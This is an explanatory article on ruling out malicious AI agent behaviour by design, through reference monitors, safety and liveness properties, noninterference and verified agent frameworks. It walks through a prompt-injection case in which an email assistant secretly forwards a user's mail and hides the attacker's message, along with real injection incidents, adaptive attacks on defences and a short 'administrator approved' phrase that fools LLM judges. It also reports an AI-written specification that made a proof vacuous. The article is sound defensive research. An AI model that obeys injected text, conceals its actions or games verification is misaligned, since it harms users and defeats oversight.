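# Ruling out malicious behaviour by AI agents by design: what formal guarantees can and cannot cover

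## What does it mean to rule out an attack by design?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act for a user. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, which is a request for an action outside the model such as sending an email or deleting a file, the software carries it out. Agents read mail, browse the web, edit code and move money. Much of what they read comes from strangers, some of whom write text meant to make the agent act against its user.

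Developers mostly defend against this by testing many attacks and fixing whatever lets one through. A different approach borrows from formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves that a program has a stated property. It aims to build the software around the model so that certain harmful actions provably cannot occur, whatever text the model produces. The proof covers only the actions that someone has written down, and it depends on assumptions that someone has to check.

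### The email assistant

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an assistant with two tools, `fetch_mail` and `send_email`. Its user, Michelle, asks it to fetch and summarise her mail. In an email to her, an attacker claims that compliance rules require an external backup of the mailbox, and instructs the assistant to send a summary to an outside address without asking Michelle to confirm or telling her about it. The assistant calls `send_email` with a summary of her correspondence, including a seed-round proposal and an urgent query about securities rules. It then gives Michelle a summary that omits the attacker's message.

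This is a prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if the user had given them. The email is untrusted content, meaning text the agent reads that an attacker may have written. Web pages and shared documents are also untrusted content, and so are some tool descriptions, which the model reads to learn what each tool does.

Real products have had the same weakness. In 2025 the firm Aim Security found an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email from outside led Copilot to retrieve other data and encode them in a web request that the attacker could observe. The recipient did not have to click anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed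 it and reported no known exploitation against customers. On 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more email attacks that made Copilot leak data. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that the researchers know of no affected customers. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant.

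### Three responses to the same email

One response is to change the model or its input. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, mark untrusted passages with special delimiters, or filter text before it reaches the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had reported failure rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences that only rearrange or mark up the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the malicious step as an access check that the agent had to complete before continuing the user's task.

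Defences inside the model still stop many attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) states that they offer no guarantee, which is a weaker claim than that they always fail. The paper was written by employees of a security vendor, which has an interest in defences outside the model.

Another response is to monitor the agent and stop it if it misbehaves. Somebody can review its logs, but only after the summary has been sent. The software can ask Michelle to approve each tool call, but Meijer expects that she will soon click "Allow" without reading. A state machine can also track the tool calls as they happen and stop everything when it detects mail going to an external domain. Meijer objects that the agent has already retrieved and processed private mail by then, so some exposure is inevitable.

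The objection seems too strong for this example. Michelle asked the assistant to fetch her mail, and nothing reaches the attacker until a message leaves, so the check has to come before the send. A program that reads the log a second later can't prevent it. From here on, "runtime monitor" means a trusted component that every tool call must pass through and that allows or denies each one, so the mail server never receives the forbidden message. The objection is stronger when a task has several steps and stopping at the fifth leaves the first four done.

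The remaining response is to design the software so that it cannot send the forbidden email. The crudest way is to remove `send_email`, which the assistant does not need for a summary. If Michelle does want the assistant to write to colleagues, the tool can accept only addresses at her firm. Or the software can use a verifier, a program that accepts an action, a plan or a piece of software only if it can establish that it obeys the rules. In Meijer's proposal, a verifier checks the whole plan of tool calls before any of them runs. With the address restriction in place, the malicious email still arrives, and the model may still follow its instructions and produce a well-formed request to email the attacker, but the request has no effect.

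### Why testing cannot settle the matter

One successful email is enough to prove that an attack exists, but proving by testing that none exists would require trying every possible message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 possible messages that are a hundred pieces long. Trying each message once would not be enough either, because a model can answer the same input differently on another run. Meijer compares evaluations of AI models to ordinary software tests, which can reveal bugs but cannot prove their absence, and adds that this randomness makes the evaluations resemble flaky tests, which pass only some of the time.

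Statistical testing gives only limited assurance against an attacker. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 emails at random from some source of attacks and none of them works. The tester can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of emails from that source would succeed. But an attacker, instead of sampling from that source, searches for an email that works and can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

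The problem is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) discussed "tiger teams", groups who tested computer systems by trying to break into them. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but Anderson argued that if a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown. At the time, no known team had failed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, traced the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, and showing that a system meets it requires anticipating every possible threat. As Nasr and colleagues note, cryptographers deal with this by defining security against all attackers who have a stated amount of computing power, instead of against a list of known attacks.

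### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee for an agent has the same "for all" in it. For Michelle's assistant it might run: for every email an attacker could send, and for every output the model could give, no message goes to an address outside the firm, provided certain assumptions hold. In symbols:

A ⇒ for all u ∈ U and all m ∈ M, E(u, m) ⊆ P

Here U is the set of all texts the attacker could place in front of the agent, and M is the set of all outputs the model could produce. E(u, m) is the set of events that take effect when the agent reads u and the model produces m. P is the set of events that the policy permits. A policy is a precise written rule about which actions or data flows are allowed, and the literature often calls it a specification when someone proves something against it. A stands for the assumptions.

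The guarantee is strong mainly because it holds for all m ∈ M, where M contains every possible model output. The proof therefore doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do, and it holds even if the attacker writes the model's output directly. A cleverer injection can only lead the model to produce a different member of M, which the proof already covers.

The proof for the address rule is short. A small wrapper around the mail server compares the part of the recipient's address after the @ sign with the firm's domain, forwards the message if the two are equal, and blocks it otherwise. Assume that every outgoing message passes through the wrapper. Since the wrapper forwards only messages addressed to the firm's domain, no message goes to an outside address.

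The proof can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the programmer only checked that the address ends in "valleysharks.com", the firm's domain in Meijer's example. An outsider could then register "notvalleysharks.com" and receive the mail. Anyone who tried to prove the rule for that wrapper would get stuck on the last step and find the bug. Now suppose the wrapper is right, but a colleague's mailbox forwards everything to a private account. The proof is still valid, and the mail leaves the firm anyway. The forwarding settings belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the mail server and the operating system.

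The set U comes from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, sees and wants. Anderson put this first among the steps in building a secure system. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard for agents, the attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the system's design, including its defences, and adapts to them. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights or the enforcing software, and the user's own words are trusted. That last assumption can easily be wrong, because a user may paste an attacker's text into the chat or may be the attacker. Meijer considers a user who asks for a summary and, in passing, for a copy to be sent to an outsider. The address rule still holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on where the request came from, while a defence that trusts whatever the user typed fails.

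Such a proof rules out an attack class, meaning all attacks that produce a given kind of effect, however they are worded. Sending mail to outsiders is one class. The email about compliance is one attack in that class, and a filter that catches the phrase "legal compliance" blocks that attack and perhaps a few similar ones. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways, so blocking the versions one by one can go on for a long time. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through one shared flaw.

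Defining the class by its effect also shows what it leaves out. In EchoLeak, the data left through a web request, without any mail tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, in which an email contained hidden instructions for OpenAI's research agent to visit a web address with the stolen data written into it. A correct proof about `send_email` would not have stopped either attack. Michelle presumably wants nothing from her mailbox to reach outsiders by any route, which is a far larger class and harder to state. The address rule also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the summary she reads. An agent that does nothing satisfies every policy of this kind, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately, with benchmarks.

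### Earlier guarantees of this kind

The closest precedent comes from databases. Programs query databases in SQL, and carelessly written websites used to build a query by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed `'; DROP TABLE users; --` into a name field could end the intended query early and add a command that deleted the table of users. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before filling in the visitor's text, which it can then treat only as a value. This protection holds for every string a visitor could type, so no one has to recognise malicious input. David C writes that this kind of attack is now rare on websites.

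The trick depends on SQL having a grammar, which lets a parser decide which parts of a query are commands before it sees the visitor's text. English has no equivalent. "Send the summary to accounts" is an instruction when Michelle types it and information when it appears in a colleague's email. The model receives the developer's instructions, the request and the emails as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can wrap the email in tags, but the tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the text inside them as data. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which models did not usably separate instructions from data, and in which neither prompting nor further training reliably fixed this. Some tasks also don't allow a clean separation. If Michelle tells the assistant to add any meeting request to her calendar,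 the content of a stranger's email is supposed to determine what the assistant does.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, and doubts that anyone will ever cure prompt injection in the same way. He prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can persuade it to use. Meijer uses the SQL injection comparison to argue for a cure, but both want deterministic checks, outside the model, on what the system does. David C's warning still matters because the design does not remove the injection. The model remains as easy to fool as before, though the design can rule out a particular consequence.

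The idea of such a check goes back to Anderson, who was worried about hostile users on shared military computers. He proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson checked a commercial operating system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these three requirements. Most of it ran in a mode that switched the memory checks off, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse.

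The list still helps find faults in an agent's design. If Michelle's assistant can edit the file of approved domains, its monitor can be tampered with. If it can also load images from the web, some data can leave without passing through the monitor. And if the monitor is itself a language model, nobody can analyse it completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder added eight design principles, and the address rule already follows several of them. Access decisions should rest on permission, so the wrapper lists the domains it accepts and refuses the rest. Omissions from this list get noticed because a colleague who receives no mail complains, whereas an attacker missing from a list of banned addresses would go unnoticed. Each program should have only the privileges it needs, which is the argument for giving a summariser no send tool. They also warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms that are logically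 impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

Before running a compiled program, Java and .NET, two widely used software platforms, verify that it respects the types of its data and uses only the memory and functions open to it, without relying on trust in its author. Meijer takes this as the model for checking an agent's plans. The verifier does not establish that a program will stay within the bounds of a list, so the platform checks each access while the program runs. Agents also need both kinds of check. A verifier can settle whatever follows from the plan alone, and a runtime monitor must handle the rest, such as a recipient's address that the assistant learns only by reading the mail.

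## Which properties of an agent's behaviour can be checked?

The address rule for Michelle's assistant concerns one event at a time, so a monitor can check each outgoing message's recipient without keeping a record of earlier messages. Much of what Michelle wants is harder to state that way. "Delete nothing I haven't approved" concerns the order of events, "finish the summary" concerns an event that hasn't happened yet, and "leak nothing from my inbox" concerns more than one run. Computer scientists have sorted such requirements into kinds since the 1970s, and the kind largely determines whether a monitor can enforce a requirement or someone has to prove it in advance.

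### Bad things and good things

A run of the assistant is a sequence of events. For example, the assistant might call `fetch_mail`, then `send_email` to a colleague, then show a summary on Michelle's screen. If the assistant never shuts down, the sequence is infinite. Here, a property is the set P of runs that satisfy a given requirement.

A safety property says that something bad never happens. More exactly, any run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, and beyond repair:

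σ ∉ P ⇒ some finite beginning of σ has no continuation in P

The address rule is a safety property because a record that ends with a message to an outsider already shows the breach. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety", but it also covers rules that have nothing to do with preventing harm, such as a rule that all emails be in lower case.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as Michelle getting her summary. Every finite record of the agent's behaviour has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite record can show a breach. Even after a thousand useless tool calls, the summary could still arrive on the next one.

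Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness". Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the first formal definition of liveness and proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, as Clarkson and Schneider recount in *Hyperproperties* (2009). If Michelle says "delete the old drafts, but only once I've approved", the safety part is that nothing is deleted before she approves, and the liveness part is that the drafts are eventually deleted.

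### Stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a mechanism that only observes the steps of one run, and stops the run before a forbidden step, can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose every breach shows in a finite record of the run. The mechanism sees only the current run, so whether that run complies can't depend on other runs. The run may end at any moment, so the mechanism can't allow a breach that a later step might repair. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

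The monitor can be a small state machine. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. For Michelle's assistant, the monitor would start in the state "nothing read", in which it allows every call. A call to `fetch_mail` moves it to "mail read", in which it refuses any message to an outsider. The monitor needs one bit of memory to track these states. If several monitors check every call, the assistant obeys all their rules, so Michelle's firm can write each rule separately. Schneider adds that refusing a call and letting the program try something else, instead of ending the run, does not allow a monitor to enforce any additional policies.

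A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "Michelle gets an answer within ten minutes". A record of ten minutes without an answer shows the violation, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule sets the limit in tool calls instead of minutes, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent at the limit, though Michelle then gets no answer. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, includes this limitation in the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor inside the assistant can only observe incoming mail, so it cannot enforce "no attacker writes to Michelle".

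Stopping breaches as they happen is also easier than ruling them out beforehand. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no finite rulebook can certify every safe program.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more properties if it may alter the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). These are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They can store an action while reporting success to the program, then release the stored actions once the whole sequence is acceptable. For example, a rule might say that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, since the record could always come later. An edit automaton enforces it by withholding the program's actions until the program writes the record.

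The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. All safety properties and some liveness properties qualify. "The program eventually closes every file it opens" does not, because a program could always open the next file before closing the previous one. It would eventually close each file, but after it opened the first, at least one file would always be open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release the actions it is holding.

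This works for an agent's edits to a draft or changes to a database, which can wait, but not for email. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply, and then undo the sending.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to AI agents. Ray's gate is a runtime monitor that may also replace a tool call. It must leave alone any run that obeys the policy, and Ray assumes that calls cannot be undone once they take effect. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce exactly those safety policies that permit at least one run and whose acceptable records the gate can recognise with the kind of memory it has. Being able to replace calls does not let the gate enforce any more policies.

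Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation came. Ray's gate has to decide at once, before any confirmation can come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have satisfied the rule. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If the bank lets the software place a payment on hold, the gate no longer has to decide at once, and the designer has something like an edit automaton again.

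Ray's running example is an assistant with email and payments under three policies. The first is that it sends nothing after the user revokes access, which the gate can enforce by storing one bit. The second caps the daily transfers to each recipient at an amount c. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, allows a transfer of v only if the total plus v is at most c, and relies on a trusted clock for the date. The third is that the assistant never emails personal data to an unapproved recipient. This policy has the same form as the other two, but the gate cannot compute whether a text contains personal data, so it has to rely on a classifier, which is sometimes wrong.

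### What a rule can mention

Whether a rule can be checked therefore depends on the terms it is written in as well as on how it unfolds in time. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls a property boundary-enforceable if it can be written as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the recorded state s before an action, the action a with its arguments, the event e that reaches the outside world, and the state s′ afterwards. For the spending cap, s holds the amount spent today, a is the requested transfer, e is either the transfer or "no effect", and Π requires the total in s′ to be at most the cap c.

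Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and non-deception outside this class. "The assistant never shows Michelle a false summary" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo showing her one, but the record may not show whether a summary is false. Suppose the summary says that an investor has the money ready, as the investor's email claims. Two runs could agree in every event, argument and stored value while the investor has the money in one and is lying in the other. A condition on the record gives the same result for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them.

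Michelle might settle for a summary that agrees with her emails, which are in the record. Checking this doesn't depend on the outside world, but it still requires understanding English, which nobody has reduced to an exact rule. Designers can write exact rules for parts of the check, such as requiring every amount and date in the summary to appear in one of the emails. This would catch an invented figure but miss a summary that says the investor "refused" two million pounds when the email says "offered".

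The designer can also have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the difficult word applies, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the judge. Ray had 23 models score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. With its threshold set to miss at most 10% of the attackers' instructions, the small open model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of them but blocked 78% of the users' tasks. When Ray added sixteen tokens claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of attackers' instructions missed at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

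These models judged bare instructions without any context, which probably made the test harder than real use. In another test, Ray paired identical tool calls and told the judge whether the instruction behind each came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half, but a judge with 3 billion did so only 56% of the time. Context helps a capable judge, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, because the attacker may write some of the text the judge reads.

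Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that a rule about sending works only if its definition of "send" includes them all. The web requests in EchoLeak were one such way. Moon and Varshney make this an explicit assumption, called effect exclusivity, that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface the rule describes.

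### Why "no secret leaks" needs two runs

Suppose the only secret in Michelle's inbox is whether her seed round has closed. An outside supplier, whom she has approved as a recipient, asks for a meeting, and she tells the assistant to reply. In one run the round has closed, and the assistant writes "Tuesday suits us." In another, identical except that the round is still open, it writes "Thursday suits us." Neither message mentions the round, and both would pass any reasonable rule about recipients and content. But a supplier who knows how the assistant behaves can tell from the day whether the round has closed. An attacker could cause this behaviour with an injected instruction.

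Whether the first run leaks depends on what the assistant would have written if the secret had been different. The same run is harmless if the assistant always proposes Tuesday. The requirement therefore cannot be defined as a set of acceptable runs, and no monitor can detect a breach from the events of one run.

Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. A property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey by Finkbeiner (2025), lists knowledge and robustness alongside information flow as concepts that require comparing several runs. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty.

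The requirement in the supplier example is noninterference: changing the secret inputs changes nothing the attacker can observe. For a deterministic system, with obs(σ) for what the attacker observes in run σ, it reads:

for all runs σ and τ with the same non-secret inputs, obs(σ) = obs(τ)

Noninterference also has an integrity form, in which changing the untrusted inputs changes no trusted output. If the choice of recipients counts as a trusted output, two runs that differ only in an attacker's email must send mail to the same people, which rules out the attack on Michelle.

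Language models complicate the definition because they can give different replies to the same input. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a version for such systems, which requires only that anything an outsider could observe with one value of the secret is also possible with any other value. That seems too weak for an agent, because it would allow an assistant to propose Tuesday nine times in ten when the round has closed and one time in ten when it hasn't. A stricter definition has to compare how likely each observation is under different values of the secret.

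The weaker version can also fail when a system's behaviour is restricted. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If it is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret, even though it does nothing it couldn't do before. Safety properties never fail this way, because removing runs cannot add a bad one. An update that only narrowed the range of an agent's replies would therefore leave a safety property intact but might break the weaker version.

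Designers can prove noninterference or have a monitor enforce a stricter policy. Comparing two finite runs is enough to show a breach of the deterministic form, so designers can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and prove that the attacker's observations of the copies never differ. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a different policy that implies its absence. The two-state rule about mail is such a policy, and it would stop the assistant from answering the supplier at all.

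Another way is to change what the program receives. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No monitor can enforce this, but a tool that rewrites the program before it runs can, by omitting the file from every directory listing. Nobody then has to decide whether the program would have leaked anything. In Michelle's case, `fetch_mail` could leave out the thread about the seed round. Both runs would then start from the same input, but the assistant couldn't summarise that thread for her.

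### Eight requirements for an assistant

The table applies these distinctions to an assistant like Michelle's.

| Requirement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It reads files in one folder only | Safety | A monitor works out the real location of each file, following any shortcuts, and compares it with the folder |
| It writes only to recipients on a list | Safety | A monitor compares every address with the list, including copied and hidden recipients |
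| Its spending stays under a daily cap | Safety | A monitor keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap; it needs a trusted clock |
| It deletes only what the user has approved | Safety | A monitor records approvals that arrive through a channel the agent cannot write to, and matches each deletion to one |
| Nothing flows from the inbox to outsiders | Hyperproperty (noninterference) | A proof compares pairs of runs, or a monitor enforces a stricter safety rule |
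| It finishes the task | Liveness | A monitor cannot force it; with a deadline, a monitor can report failure, and tests can measure how often it occurs |
| The summary is true | Safety in form, but the record does not settle what is true | A person or model judges it, with errors; exact checks cover fragments such as figures and dates |
| The user is not manipulated | Unclear without an agreed definition | Studies with people give evidence; monitors can enforce only narrow substitutes, such as a ban on countdown timers |

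Manipulation, in the last row, is the hardest to check because it depends on what happens in Michelle's mind, which the software doesn't record. It may also depend on what she would have decided if the assistant had put things differently. If so, checking for it would mean comparing runs, as with secrets, except that one side of the comparison would be a choice Michelle never made.

### Security as a game

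Cryptographers write their definitions of security as games between a system and an attacker. The same method gives a definition for systems built on language models, and it takes in the lower rows of the table as well. Let φ(prompt, context, result) equal 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. The context is whatever the system supplies besides the user's prompt, such as emails and the output of tools. The system first runs without an attacker, and p is the probability that φ equals 1. Then an attacker joins, with powers from a fixed list: to inspect the trained model, alter its training data, write part of the context, or query the model. The attacker wins if φ equals 0, and the attacker's advantage is

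Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

The subtraction removes the mistakes the system makes without any attack. The system is secure up to a bound ε if no attacker with feasible computing power has an advantage above ε. The game must also exclude trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants fly and then asking it about elephants.

Under this definition, anyone who claims security must state a threat model and the size of ε, which makes claims easier to compare. The definition doesn't provide a way to check those claims, because no program computes φ. A designer can partly solve this by splitting φ into a helpful part and a harmless part, and having a separate component accept or reject each result according to the harmless part. If a written policy like those in the first four rows of the table defines "harmless", a program can decide whether a result is harmless.

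The definition has a gap when it comes to secrets, because φ is applied to one result at a time. For "Tuesday suits us", φ has the same value whether or not the assistant would have written "Thursday" had the round still been open. Cryptographers had the same problem with encryption, and they compare two cases using a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to guess which it is.

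## Can a guarantee hold whatever the model outputs?

The address rule for Michelle's mail holds for every model output because a short wrapper stands between the model and the mail server. Proving anything about a whole agent framework is harder, because the framework turns the model's requests into tool calls, returns the results to the model, keeps a history and chooses what runs next, and a mistake in any of these could let a forbidden action through. Moon and Varshney prove rules for a small but complete framework without assuming anything about the model. They call the method containment verification and compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when the active controls fail.

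### A procedure that may return anything

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can declare a Dafny procedure without a body, giving only the type of value it returns. The verifier has to allow for every value of that type, a technique known as havoc. Moon and Varshney put such a procedure in place of the model. It returns an `Action`, and the framework's author fixes in advance which kinds of action exist.

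Suppose Michelle wants notes on the documents in her folder `/seed`. Her assistant could make do with three kinds of action:

`Action = Read(path) | Call(tool) | Stop`

The path and the tool name can be any text. For each action the framework produces an event, which is what happens outside the model: `read(p)`, `call(t)` or `none`. The policy always permits `none`. It permits `read(p)` if the file p lies in `/seed`, and `call(t)` if t is on a list of allowed tools, which here contains only her calendar. To prove that the framework obeys the policy, someone goes through the kinds of action:

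- `Read(p)`: the framework works out the file's real location. If that is in `/seed`, it opens the file, and the policy permits the event `read(p)`. Otherwise it does nothing, and the event is `none`.
- `Call(t)`: the framework looks for t on the list. If t is there, it runs the tool, and the policy permits `call(t)`. Otherwise the event is `none`.
- `Stop`: the framework halts, and the event is `none`.

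These five cases cover all of the infinitely many possible paths and tool names. If an injected instruction leads the model to return `Read("/payroll/2026.csv")`, the framework does nothing, as it would for any other file outside the folder.

A limit on the number of steps, say 50, depends on what happened earlier, so the framework keeps a count n of the steps taken and blocks every action once n reaches 50. At the start, n is 0. If n is at most 50 before a step, it is still at most 50 afterwards, because the framework either blocks the action and leaves n unchanged or adds 1 to a number below 50. By induction, n never exceeds 50 in a run of any length.

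### From a sketch to a real program

Real frameworks are more complex, so Moon and Varshney describe theirs twice. An abstract machine contains little beyond what the policy mentions, while a second machine models the program itself, including its history and its position in the workflow. Both are transition systems. A transition system has states (one of which is the starting state), actions, events, and a relation that specifies which event and next state can follow when an action arrives in a given state. Every action must have a possible outcome in every state, so a refused action counts as a step whose event has no effect.

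Each machine has its own policy, a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) as before: Π_M for the abstract machine and Π_I for the program. The program "refines" the abstract machine if someone can define which of their states correspond, and which of their events, so that three conditions hold:

1. The two starting states correspond.
2. Whenever the two machines are in corresponding states and the program takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, to a corresponding state.
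3. For each such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies Π_M, the program's step satisfies Π_I.

In Michelle's case, the abstract event might be "a read inside the folder", while the program's event is opening `/seed/plan.docx`. Condition 3 then fails if opening any file outside the folder corresponds to "a read inside the folder".

If an abstract machine satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the program refines that machine, then the soundness theorem guarantees that the program satisfies Π_I at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

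The proof applies to any run of the program. By condition 1, the two machines start in corresponding states. By condition 2, the program's first step has a matching abstract step that leaves the machines in corresponding states again, so the condition also applies to the second step and every step after that. The matching steps form a run of the abstract machine with exactly the actions the model chose. Every run of the abstract machine satisfies Π_M, so this one does too, and condition 3 lets us apply the result to each step of the program. The argument doesn't depend on how the model chose its actions. It also covers a model that answers at random, because any single run still has one definite sequence of actions.

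### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which a developer lays out an agent's work as a graph. Each node does one job and returns a label, and the main loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. They verified an interface with four kinds of action and proved three invariants, which are statements that hold in every state the program can reach. The invariants are that every file path in the record lies under the workspace folder, every recorded tool call names an allowed tool, and the number of steps stays within a set limit.

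Moon and Varshney made four runs on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the main loop, and compiled the verified source into Python. When they fed the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The machine that models the program leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so the proof doesn't cover them.

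The folder invariant may admit files outside the workspace. Its formal statement treats a path as inside the workspace if the path `StartsWith` the workspace's name. If `StartsWith` is an ordinary text comparison and the workspace is `/seed`, the invariant admits both `/seed-archive/salaries.csv` and `/seed/../payroll.csv`, which the operating system resolves to a file outside the folder. Ending the workspace's name with a slash would exclude the first path but not the second.

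Anthropic's software that gives AI models access to a user's files once contained this mistake. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes how a user who gave Claude access to `/mnt/finance/data` also gave it access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. The flaw's entry in the public OSV database, *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the fixed versions. An attempted proof would have exposed the similar bug in the address wrapper, because the rule there was correct. But in the folder invariant, the faulty comparison is part of the rule, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

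### Specifications written by AI models

Building the two machines and the proof by hand takes specialists a long time, so Moon and Varshney had AI models do it. Their seven-phase pipeline used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the framework's code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specifications and proofs. When Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline sorted the failure by cause and had the model try again, changing only the proof file. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

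A bad proof from a model does little harm, since Dafny rejects it. A bad specification is more dangerous because Dafny may accept a proof of something useless. For example, a model that has read the code might describe what the code already does and present this as the requirement. Moon and Varshney therefore withhold the code from the step that writes the safety property, which gets only a description of the interface and a template of properties. They call this an information barrier. It stops the model from copying the code into the requirement, but a requirement can be empty for other reasons, so each specification also has to pass three gates:

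- **Resolution.** Dafny must parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the proof's central invariant down to almost nothing and empties the supporting lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demanded too little.
- **Discrimination.** A model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, and verification must fail again.

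Every specification passed all three gates, including one with an empty condition. The document-retrieval workflow has a list called `docs_read` and a list of approved documents, but the template had fields only for `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`. With the barrier in place, the model used these fields to represent documents. The condition that every entry in `tool_calls` must be allowed therefore expressed the right rule about documents, but under misleading names.

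For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline without the barrier. The model then had information showing that `docs_read` had no counterpart in the template, and it specified that `tool_calls` never changes. The list therefore stays empty in every run, which makes the condition that every entry is allowed trivially true. Dafny proved the condition, but it put no limit on the documents the agent could read.

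The gates missed this because they damage the core of the proof and check that the proof breaks, but don't examine each safety condition separately. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that, for each condition, some reachable state contains an entry the condition applies to.

Four runs are little evidence that the barrier helps, but a larger comparison also suggests that it does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined AI-written specifications that had let incorrect code through. For all three models studied, more of these specifications failed because the faulty code had misled the model than because they were merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, the faulty code had misled the model in 82% of these cases.

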